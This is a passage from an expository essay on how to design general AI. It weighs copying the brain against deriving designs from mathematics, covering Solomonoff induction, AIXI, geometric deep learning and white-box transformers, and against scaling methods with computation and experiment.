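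But this difference in goals is mostly a reason to leave out certain drives and reflexes, and Byrnes already leaves out most of them, since he would copy only the brain's learning algorithm and a few drives. Learning quickly from experience helps with both reproduction and problem-solving, so the difference in goals does little to explain why brains would lack a better way to learn, and someone who claims to have found one must give another reason.

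Evolution's limits may be a reason not to copy its designs. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and exert only weak chemical forces. That is why no animal has diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, and why Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that any could have evolved fast silicon chips. Different materials can also favour different procedures. Laydevant and colleagues imagine creatures on another planet that think with laser light, which carries information over long distances with much less energy than nerve fibres do, and expect their brains to be organised quite differently from ours. They also cite Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its procedure suited its special-purpose chips, which could examine enormous numbers of positions, but no human player could have carried it out.

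Selection also works slowly. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, so selection has had almost no time to adapt human brains to reading, let alone to programming.

Bostrom and Sandberg note that an argument from missing materials fails if evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means. The absence of silicon explains why neurons are slower than transistors, but not why brains lack some learning procedure that neurons could have run. Anyone who claims to have found such a procedure has to argue that no series of viable steps led to it. That is easy to show for a nerve whose development anatomists understand, but much harder for a learning procedure, because nobody knows for certain which one brains use.

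### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, said in a 2026 interview that he had "always believed" that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter (excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*). He changed his mind when he realised that digital machines could share knowledge in a way that brains can't.

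Suppose an engineer makes a thousand copies of a network and trains each on different data. Each copy computes how its data would change every weight, and the engineer applies the average of these changes to all the copies. With only two copies, if one would raise a weight by 0.03 and the other would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. The copies remain identical, and each learns from the data that all of them have seen. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) gives this as the reason chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

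According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. If speech conveys about 40 bits a second, it would take around 800 years to say that much. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because many of the trillion bits are probably redundant, whereas a good explanation is already a summary.

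Two brains can't share what they have learned by averaging the strengths of their synapses, because no two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, and a synapse's strength is useful only with the particular cells around it. People instead have to teach by speaking and acting while others imitate them, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

Hinton traces the difference between digital computers and brains to energy. Digital computers require a lot of power and precise manufacturing, but exactly the same model can run on different machines. A brain computes with little energy by exploiting the peculiarities of its own cells, so what it has learned dies with it. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". An animal that had to find its own food could hardly have met the energy needs of digital computation, but a technology company can.

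This answers Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge well, but it is an argument for digital hardware. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns and programmers ran the same procedure on ordinary chips, copies of the program could share their weights too, provided that averaging the changes gave sensible results. Hinton's argument is therefore strong against building machines from brain-like parts that vary individually, but weak against using brain-like procedures. But he adds that digital machines can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

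Pooling divides the work of learning among many copies but doesn't reduce the total amount of experience they need. This isn't a problem when a system can learn from a large library, but pooling helps little with a new disease that doctors have seen in only three patients.

### Would the brain look any different?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's intricacy doesn't imply that an intelligent machine must be intricate too. He imagines a world in which a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough for transformative AI, and concludes that in such a world "my brain would still look the way it does".

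Evolution's designs may be a poor template for AI for several reasons. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth and movement much harder, so selection would favour clever modules that did the same work in less space. A childhood ten times longer would increase the risk of being eaten before adulthood, so instincts would replace some learning. Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can accumulate small optimisations that a human team would never bother to find. Finally, a capable brain without built-in drives might not pursue food, safety or mates, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to direct its intelligence towards reproduction and contribute little to the intelligence itself.

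The argument is about how strongly the brain's complex appearance supports the claim that intelligence requires complexity. Suppose an evolved brain would have a 99% chance of looking complex if intelligence required complexity, and a 95% chance if it didn't. Seeing a complex brain then multiplies the odds that intelligence requires complexity by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which barely changes them. The percentages are invented, but if Kokotajlo's reasons are sound, the true ones must be close together.

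Kokotajlo compares AI with aircraft. A sceptic in the 1890s could have listed many things that birds did and machines didn't, such as flapping, sensing small eddies in the air, regrowing feathers and soaring effortlessly for long distances. Nobody fully understood how birds did these things. Aircraft didn't need most of them, and they flew despite using energy far less efficiently than birds do. Kokotajlo thinks a sceptic who claims that some feature of the brain stands in the way of AI must argue both that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't soon work out how to supply it.

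Aircraft did need a light, powerful engine. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. The Wright brothers' engine was close to that level. More power wouldn't have made a bad design fly, and Kokotajlo says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. But more power would have made a working design easier to find, because cruder designs would have sufficed. He expects larger networks and longer training to make working AI designs easier to find in the same way.

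Kokotajlo himself considers the precedent weak evidence. It is a single case, and the engine data are incomplete. But later progress in language models supports the general point. They lack most of the brain's known machinery and can now do research-level mathematics, so not all of that machinery can be necessary for difficult reasoning.

But if a brain would look complex whether or not the complexity mattered, as Kokotajlo argues, then its complexity shows neither that a builder must copy it nor that a builder can safely ignore it. His argument removes a reason to treat the brain's features as requirements, but it gives no reason to avoid them. His own method also relies on biology for benchmarks. He used bird muscle to judge when engines were strong enough for flight, and he takes a human brain's size and a human lifetime's training as a milestone for AI.

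### What the pioneers of flight took from birds

The history of flight also supports learning from nature. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal measured the lift on curved surfaces modelled on birds' wings and published the results in an 1889 book that presented bird flight as the basis of aviation. From 1891 until a fatal crash in 1896, he flew gliders with fixed, curved wings, and the curve proved useful to later designers. He also built machines with flapping wingtips, but they never achieved powered flight.

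The Wright brothers had read Lilienthal and watched birds. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers controlled their gliders and their 1903 powered aeroplane by twisting the wings in a similar way. They chose the wing shape with the help of a wind tunnel and used propellers, which no bird has, for thrust.

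According to *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, engineers normally learn from nature by studying an animal, working out general principles, using whatever tools they have and testing the results. To build a flying machine, for example, they don't copy the whole animal or imitate evolution by breeding generations of machines.

Orville Wright later played down what the brothers had learned from birds. In a 1941 letter, he recalled that they had worked out certain principles first and then watched birds to see whether the birds used them too. If he remembered correctly, birds served mainly as a check on ideas the brothers already had, though Wilbur's letter suggests that birds were also a source of ideas. Under either account, the brothers did not require their aircraft to resemble a bird.

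Kokotajlo had heard that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and experimented quickly. He replies that insight determined who invented the aeroplane, but the decade in which it was invented depended on engines. That answer may be enough for a forecaster, who wants to know the decade. A laboratory designing AGI has more reason to care about who builds it first, and by Kokotajlo's account, studying birds helped with that.

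The analogy with flight has the same weakness for both sides of the debate, which is that AI researchers have no agreed theory of which features of the brain are essential to intelligence, as the curve of a wing is to flight, and which are incidental, like feathers. Lilienthal and the Wrights could measure lift directly, so they soon found out when a wing was bad.

### Better designs are not always easier to find

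Together, these arguments make it very likely that designs better than the brain exist, at least for engineers' purposes. But researchers wouldn't necessarily find one sooner by ignoring the brain.

In the toy model of a laboratory that draws designs at random, a constraint that kept 1% of all designs and 20% of the good ones made the search twenty times shorter, even though it excluded most good designs. The sceptics could likewise be right that most good designs are biologically implausible and still be wrong about where to start looking.

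They could also be right on both counts. The nerve, the birth canal and the shared weights show that good designs exist outside the brain-like region, but not how common they are inside or outside it.

Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge is more useful when a builder applies it to one feature at a time. If a feature of the brain exists because food was scarce, because heads had to fit through a birth canal or because proteins can't make transistors, the builder has a good reason to drop it. If none of their answers explains the feature, it may be doing something important. In medicine, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend great caution with features nobody understands, since a mistake could injure a patient. But an AI researcher can usually remove such a feature from a small model and see whether the model still learns.

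## The case for designing from mathematics alone

One alternative to copying evolution's designs is to state exactly what problem an intelligent system has to solve and then derive the solution, much as an optician calculates the shape of a lens without examining an eye. On this view, a brain is just one physical system that approximates the solution.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, has taken the idea furthest. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he expects any model of human intelligence to be "messy" but holds that ideal rational behaviour "can indeed be completely formalized". His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) explains why a definition has to come first. With unlimited computing power, a programmer could write a program that plays perfect chess by trying every line of play, but not one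 that drives well, because nobody has stated precisely what problem a driver solves.

Supporters of this position differ in how far they take it. The blog top-carbon-chauvinist argues that evolution never designed anything, so there is no design to copy, and that engineers should rely on mathematics instead. It also rejects AGI as a goal, arguing that a machine needs a well-defined problem. Hutter wants AGI, but he lists neuroscience among the fields that can help and expects practical machines when top-down derivation meets bottom-up engineering. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) is more cautious still, although Hutter is one of its 14 authors. It treats the mathematical theory as an upper limit on intelligence and compares it to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build an engine.

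### Solomonoff's weighting of programs

Hutter's theory starts from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced a given sequence of symbols. The weight is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so an 8-bit program has a weight of 1/256. That is also the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, which is a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

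Suppose that only three programs exist, with these invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| Print 01 over and over | 8 bits | 1/256 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 12 bits | 1/4,096 |

Before any data arrive, the shortest program holds 88% of the total weight. If the sequence begins 01, that program is ruled out. After 010101, the other two still fit, with weights in a ratio of 16 to 1. The method therefore gives a probability of 16/17, or 94%, that the next symbol will be 0. If a 1 appears instead, the longest program then holds all the weight.

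The full method does this with all possible programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the probability of a string *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length. The probability that a symbol *b* comes next is *M*(*xb*)/*M*(*x*).

A short argument, which assumes nothing about neurons or people, shows that this method makes few mistakes when a short program generates the sequence. A mistake here means giving the true next symbol a probability of one half or less. If the program has length ℓ, *M* always includes its weight, so the probability of the sequence can never fall below 2^(−ℓ). Each mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, so the method can make at most ℓ mistakes. For "print 01 over and over", it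 makes no more than 8, however long the sequence runs.

### From prediction to action

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000, extends the method to an agent that acts. In each cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. The agent's life ends after cycle *m*. AIXI chooses its action by the rule

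*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that simulates a possible world, taking the agent's actions as input and returning observations and rewards. The programs run on *U*, a general-purpose computer called the reference machine. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen and then continue with one particular future. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future. Each of the other sums averages over what the world might do next, and each "max" selects the agent's best action. These sums and maxes alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next. "Arg max" gives the first action of the best plan.

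In a simple example, AIXI must repeatedly choose between two doors, and there are only two possible worlds. The left door gives a reward of 1 in both worlds. The right door gives nothing in one world, whose program is 8 bits long, and 3 in the other, whose program is 10 bits long. Weighted by program length, the worlds are 80% and 20% likely. With one turn left, the right door gives 0.6 on average, so AIXI opens the left. With ten turns left, always choosing the left door yields 10. Trying the right door once and then keeping to the better door yields 9 in the likelier world and 30 in the other, an average of 13.2, so AIXI tries it. Byrnes suggests copying curiosity from the brain as a separate drive, whereas here some exploration follows from maximising reward.

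Hutter proved that no agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable worlds, weighted in this way. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, then proposed this average as a definition of intelligence, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) supports the construction by deriving it from requirements on an agent's behaviour, including rationality and consistency over time.

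Average performance over all worlds is an odd standard for a machine that will operate in only one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Hutter similarly says that an AIXI-controlled robot would start with essentially no knowledge of our world and would run out of battery without a teacher.

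### What can be computed

No computer can run AIXI exactly. It would have to determine which programs reproduce the agent's history, but some programs run for a very long time before printing the next symbol and others never print it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell these cases apart. A computer can run all programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight to its estimate of *M*(*x*) when the right output appears. The estimate rises towards the true value, but the computer can't determine how close it is.

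*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even this kind of gradual approximation fails for AIXI. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. The action that looks better could then keep changing as the estimates improve, and no finite calculation would establish the tie. Leike and Hutter propose an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. A computer can approximate this agent in the limit.

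Hutter's own computable version considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. It outperforms any other agent within those bounds, but its computing time is on the order of *t* × 2ˡ. A limit of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, allows 10³⁰ programs. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40,000 years to run each for one step.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first practical approximation of AIXI. It replaced the set of all programs with simple predictors that use a limited stretch of recent history, and replaced exhaustive planning with random samples of possible futures. Hutter reports that the agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 he hoped that a variant would learn hundreds of arcade games.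 By 2015 DeepMind had an algorithm that learned 49 such games, but it used a neural network to estimate the value of each action and did not approximate AIXI.

That network was "model-free", meaning it learned which actions lead to reward without first learning how the world works. Most practical systems that learn from reward are model-free, but every agent that theorists had proved optimal across general environments relied on an explicit model of the world. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) closed this gap about a decade after the network appeared. Its agent, AIQI, applies Solomonoff-style weighting to predictors of future reward instead of to possible worlds. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and sometimes acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance if its set of predictors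 includes the correct one.

Recent work also repairs other parts of the theory. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, an agent that avoids an exhaustive search through plans by learning to predict its own actions. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't appear in any of the computable worlds it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses this problem by extending the theory to agents that are part of the world and share it with others like themselves.

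*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's formula also leaves out how much computation the agent itself uses, and therefore how much it saves by working something out once and reusing the result. Real machines and brains both have to save computation in this way. Brains evolved to deal with this problem, which Hutter's theory doesn't cover, and this is one reason someone might still learn from them after accepting AIXI as the definition of the goal.

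### Neural networks as approximations

Theorists are now more interested in approximating Solomonoff's predictor with neural networks. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind generated sequences by running random programs for a limited time, then trained networks to predict the next symbol. If training were perfect, the network would weigh the possible programs as Solomonoff's method does. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a language model on internet text is a limited approximation of this, because predicting text well requires finding the patterns that make it compressible. AIXI would also need explicit planning on top of such a predictor.

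In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask what happens when training is slightly imperfect. Suppose a network's total shortfall from the ideal is only 0.001 bits on average, and a world opens with a sequence that the ideal predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance. The network's next 1,000 predictions in that world could be no better than coin tosses, and its average score would barely change because such openings almost never occur.

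More generally, if the shortfall is η and a world has weight *w*, the extra error in that world can reach the order of η/*w*, even though the average over all worlds is only of the order of η. Li and Teng think this helps explain why models do well on benchmarks overall and badly on some rare tasks. Their result shows how badly an approximation could fail, but doesn't establish that trained networks do fail this way. Even so, a small average error isn't enough for AIXI's guarantees to carry over to a network. Li and Teng propose adding training data for tasks that are rare but important.

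So far, the theory has mostly explained designs that engineers had already found. AIXI has been more useful for checking designs than for suggesting them, as birds were for Orville Wright. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory isn't the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build superhuman systems before anyone unifies theory with practice.

### Deriving an architecture from symmetry

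Mathematics may be more useful for designing the parts of a network than for specifying a whole intelligence. Geometric deep learning, a programme that Michael Bronstein and colleagues set out in 2021, derives a network's structure from the symmetries of its task. A symmetry here is a change to the input that should alter the output in a predictable way, or not at all. For example, if a photograph shifts to the right, a map of the cats in it should shift by the same amount. Mathematicians call a function *f* with this property equivariant: *f*(shift(*x*)) = shift(*f*(*x*)).

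This requirement severely restricts a network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs arranged in a ring has a million weights if every input can affect every output independently. If shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount, an input's effect can depend only on its position relative to the output, which leaves 1,000 separate weights. The result is a convolution, the main operation in convolutional networks. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, only two weights remain. For each output, one weight multiplies the corresponding input and the other multiplies the sum of all the inputs.

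In the toy model of a search through designs, this is an excellent constraint where the symmetry holds. In the first case, it removes 99.9% of the free weights without excluding any layer that treats shifted inputs alike. But designers can't establish from mathematics alone whether the symmetry holds. They have to know, for example, that a rotated photograph of a galaxy still shows a galaxy, while a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

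Symmetries also cover only reversible changes. Sorting a list isn't reversible, because it discards the original order. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) describes how categorical deep learning extends the approach using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure and the maps that preserve it. Categorical deep learning replaces equivariance with the requirement that a network respect the rules by which data are put together. For instance, a list is either empty or one item followed by a shorter list. A network that respects this rule computes its answer for the whole list from the first item and its answer for the rest, applying the same step each time. Such a network is essentially a recurrent network, a design that is decades old.

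In *Position* (2024), Bruno Gavranović and colleagues proposed the framework and called it an algebraic theory of all architectures. This breadth helps in describing networks but makes the framework a weak guide to choosing one, because it can exclude architectures only after a designer has specified what structure the data have.

### Transformers derived from compression

The mathematician and computer scientist Yi Ma and his colleagues have derived something close to a transformer from a single objective. They assume that useful data, such as images, vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. The objective is therefore to turn the input into a compact code that keeps different kinds of content apart. They call the resulting networks "white-box" transformers because each layer has a known purpose.

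Their measure of compactness, the coding rate, estimates how many bits it takes to record a set of numbers to a given precision. For numbers that vary along one direction it is roughly

½ log₂(1 + *variance*/ε²),

where ε is the permitted error. With ε equal to 1, a variance of 255 costs 4 bits per number, a variance of 15 costs 2 bits, and no variation costs nothing. The objective rewards a representation whose coding rate is high for the data as a whole but low within each group of related features. It also penalises numbers other than zero, so that only a few features are active at once.

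As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, each layer of the CRATE network takes two steps towards this goal. One step compresses the pieces of an input, such as patches of an image, towards a small number of simple shapes. The calculation the researchers derived for this step closely resembles a transformer's attention operation, which mixes information between positions. The other step sets most of the features to zero. The mathematics fixes the form of both steps, but the network must still learn the shapes and features from data by backpropagation. In measurements of trained networks, successive layers made the representation more compact and sparser, as the derivation predicts.

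The derivation has not made the networks more accurate. When Ma's group introduced CRATE in 2023, a version with about 23 million weights correctly classified 70.8% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary vision transformer with about 22 million weights scored 72.4%. A larger version reached 85.1% in 2024, roughly matching large ordinary vision transformers, but only after the group enlarged the step that makes features sparse and trained on more data. The newest variant, in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026), keeps only attention layers and relies on the training loss to spread the data out.

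Ma's group now has an account of what each layer is for, which an engineer could use to diagnose faults. The account is also some evidence that transformers work for a reason unconnected with brains. That evidence would be stronger if the group had derived the design before anyone had built a transformer, since people who already know the design can choose an objective that leads to it.

### AIXI depends on its reference machine

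AIXI has one adjustable parameter, the reference machine *U* that runs the programs, although Hutter presented it as having none. A program's length depends on the machine's language, so a world that takes 10 bits to describe on one machine might take 1,000 on another.

This does limited harm to prediction. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a translation program, which adds a fixed number of bits to every description. Changing the machine therefore changes the maximum number of mistakes by a constant, which can be large.

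Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow a foolish routine. For any computable routine, however foolish, they describe a world that looks normal while the agent follows the routine but gives it zero reward forever if it ever deviates. They then construct a reference machine that makes this world 100 times as likely as all the normal possibilities together. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so, and while it follows the routine it never receives evidence that the punishment isn't real.

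In one of their examples, AIXI earns a reward for each symbol it predicts correctly. It keeps following the routine, which gets only every third symbol right, although tossing a coin would do better. Yet the biased machine is close to an ordinary one, since it needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. A pure predictor would therefore risk about 7 additional mistakes and recover, but an agent that has to act may never recover, because its actions determine what it sees.

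These results undermine the main senses in which theorists had called AIXI optimal. AIXI can score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure if its reference machine differs from the one used to define the measure, and under a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some, but Leike and Hutter show that every agent is Pareto optimal, since for any behaviour some computable world rewards exactly that behaviour. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of reference machine.

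A defender can reply that the biased machine is contrived. That seems fair, but nobody has found a neutral way to say which machines are natural. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine still has to be chosen.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Kim and Lee's AIQI acts at random some of the time, so it would eventually test the punishment. But its guarantee concerns only the distant future, and compares the agent only with the best it could do from the situation it has reached. An agent that wanders into an inescapable trap, where every action is equally useless, meets that standard. A human child doesn't have to test every cliff, partly because children inherit some caution and their parents warn them of some dangers.

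### Where the assumptions come from

The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs assumptions. David Wolpert proved versions of them in the 1990s, for learning and, with William Macready, for search. For example, three objects each carry a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees two of the labels and must guess the third. Whatever two labels it sees, exactly two of the eight possible labellings fit them, one with a 0 on the third object and one with a 1. If all eight are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, whether it follows the pattern in the labels, guesses against it or ignores the data.

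The no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to rule out a universal learner, treat all problems as equally likely, and almost all of those problems are noise. For example, fewer than one in 500 sequences of 1,000 bits has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from data that have one. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) contrasts the theorem with the same preference, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program.

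If that reply is right, a builder needs to assume only that the world is fairly simple, which is a very weak assumption and doesn't depend on facts about brains. Neural networks may already have this assumption built in. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), researchers have proved that, among all the possible settings of a wide network's weights, a disproportionate share compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting is therefore more likely to give a simple function than one might expect. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) finds that transformers tend towards more predictable distributions than their training data, and that larger transformers do so more. This finding is only indirect support, because a predictable distribution isn't necessarily simple. A distribution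 that always produces the same long, patternless string is perfectly predictable but takes a long program to describe.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that no usable method can be universal, even if the world is computable. The proof adapts a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at each step and choose a next symbol to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though a computer produced it. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. Every real learner therefore fails on some orderly sequences, and its design determines which ones.

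Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes Solomonoff's method reliable. The limit on its mistakes holds for any scheme that gives every program some weight. If the true program has weight *w*, the maximum number of mistakes is log₂(1/*w*), whether or not the weight reflects the program's length. Simplicity affects only how quickly the method learns, and other weights may be far better for a particular world. Suppose the shortest program describing everything a driver needs to know is a million bits long. Weighting by length then permits up to a million mistakes, while a scheme that happened to give the program a weight of one in a million would permit no more than 20.

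Simplicity may therefore be enough for a system to learn eventually, but not efficiently. Better weights can come from the innate expectations that Lake and colleagues want to copy from infants, or from the symmetries of geometric deep learning. For builders worried about the choice of reference machine, Genewein and colleagues suggest a third source, which is training the predictor on as much data as possible from the parts of the world that matter.

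## The case for scale and experiment over both

Researchers who start from the brain and those who start from mathematics both expect someone to work out in advance what an intelligent machine needs. Many of the engineers who built today's leading systems think such insight has mattered less than computing power. They favor taking a simple method that keeps improving with more computation and data, running it at the largest scale they can afford, and finding improvements by experiment.

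*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the classic statement of this view. In it, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin". Programs that used these methods repeatedly outperformed those that relied on knowledge researchers had built in.

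### Why built-in knowledge lost

One of Sutton's cases is the game of Go. Researchers put enormous effort into encoding human understanding of the game so that programs could search fewer moves. Sutton judges this work irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search at scale and learn by playing against themselves. DeepMind's programs support his view, since AlphaGo became superhuman after starting from records of human games, but AlphaZero played better after training without them.

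Speech recognition followed a similar course. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that required much more computation. Deep learning later replaced those models and relied even less on human knowledge of speech.

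Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which researchers usually treat as fixed. Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would, but prevents it from benefiting from more computing power. A rival without that knowledge that starts with the same computing power and doubles it every two years would catch up in less than seven years.

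The argument's weak point is its assumption that the program with built-in knowledge can't use more computation. If both programs improved at the same rate, that program would keep its tenfold head start. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says they do in practice, because hand-built knowledge complicates a program and researchers become attached to it. This is a generalisation about how people have behaved, drawn from cases in which general methods won. Sutton later told an interviewer that it describes one period of history and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

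Sutton's own account of computer vision includes a partial exception. Modern networks do without most of the older hand-designed features but still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. That assumption worked well with more computation. Yet he lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, along with simple ideas about space, objects and other agents. He therefore disagrees with both geometric deep learning, which derives networks from symmetries, and Lake and colleagues, who want machines to start with an infant's expectations about objects and people.

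### Scaling laws

Sutton's lesson tells a laboratory what kind of method to prefer, but not how much it will gain by spending more. Scaling laws supply an estimate. They describe how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as the computation *C* used in training grows. With an exponent of 0.05, close to what OpenAI researchers measured in 2020, the calculation is

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05), so ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

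Using ten times the computation reduces the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation. But the improvement is predictable, so a laboratory can train several small models, draw a line through the results and estimate how good a large model will be before paying for it, even without understanding how thinking works.

Loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. It doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

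### What this approach has produced

By late 2026, scale and experiment had produced the most capable AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by their time horizon. The leading model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it succeeded at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

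ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts a player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point difference came from the setup, so engineering as well as scale contributed to the perfect score.

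An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

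The engineers who built these systems paid little attention to biological detail, and left out spikes, most of the brain's cell types and wiring taken from anatomy. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in an October 2025 interview (*Andrej Karpathy*) that he finds it surprising when language models resemble people, "because we're not trying to build a human brain directly". The systems' success is strong evidence against requiring the missing features, but weaker evidence that brain-like designs are worse, because nobody has spent comparable sums on one.

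Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so reward a model for correct ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test scores are compatible both with an advocate of scale's view that the models lack good training signals, which more experiments might fix, and with a critic's view that they lack an ability.

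### Better methods as well as more computation

Ideas matter as well as scale. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and Kaplan says public estimates of training compute have usually been too high.

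OpenAI's figures suggest something similar. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine 13 OpenAI models and find that log-perplexity, a form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, each doubling of computation lowers the loss by a similar amount, so achieving the faster fall through scale alone would have taken seven times as many doublings a year. A laboratory that had been multiplying its computation by four each year would have had to multiply it by about 16,000 instead. Better methods or data probably explain much of the change. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so part of the fall may reflect more code in the training data.

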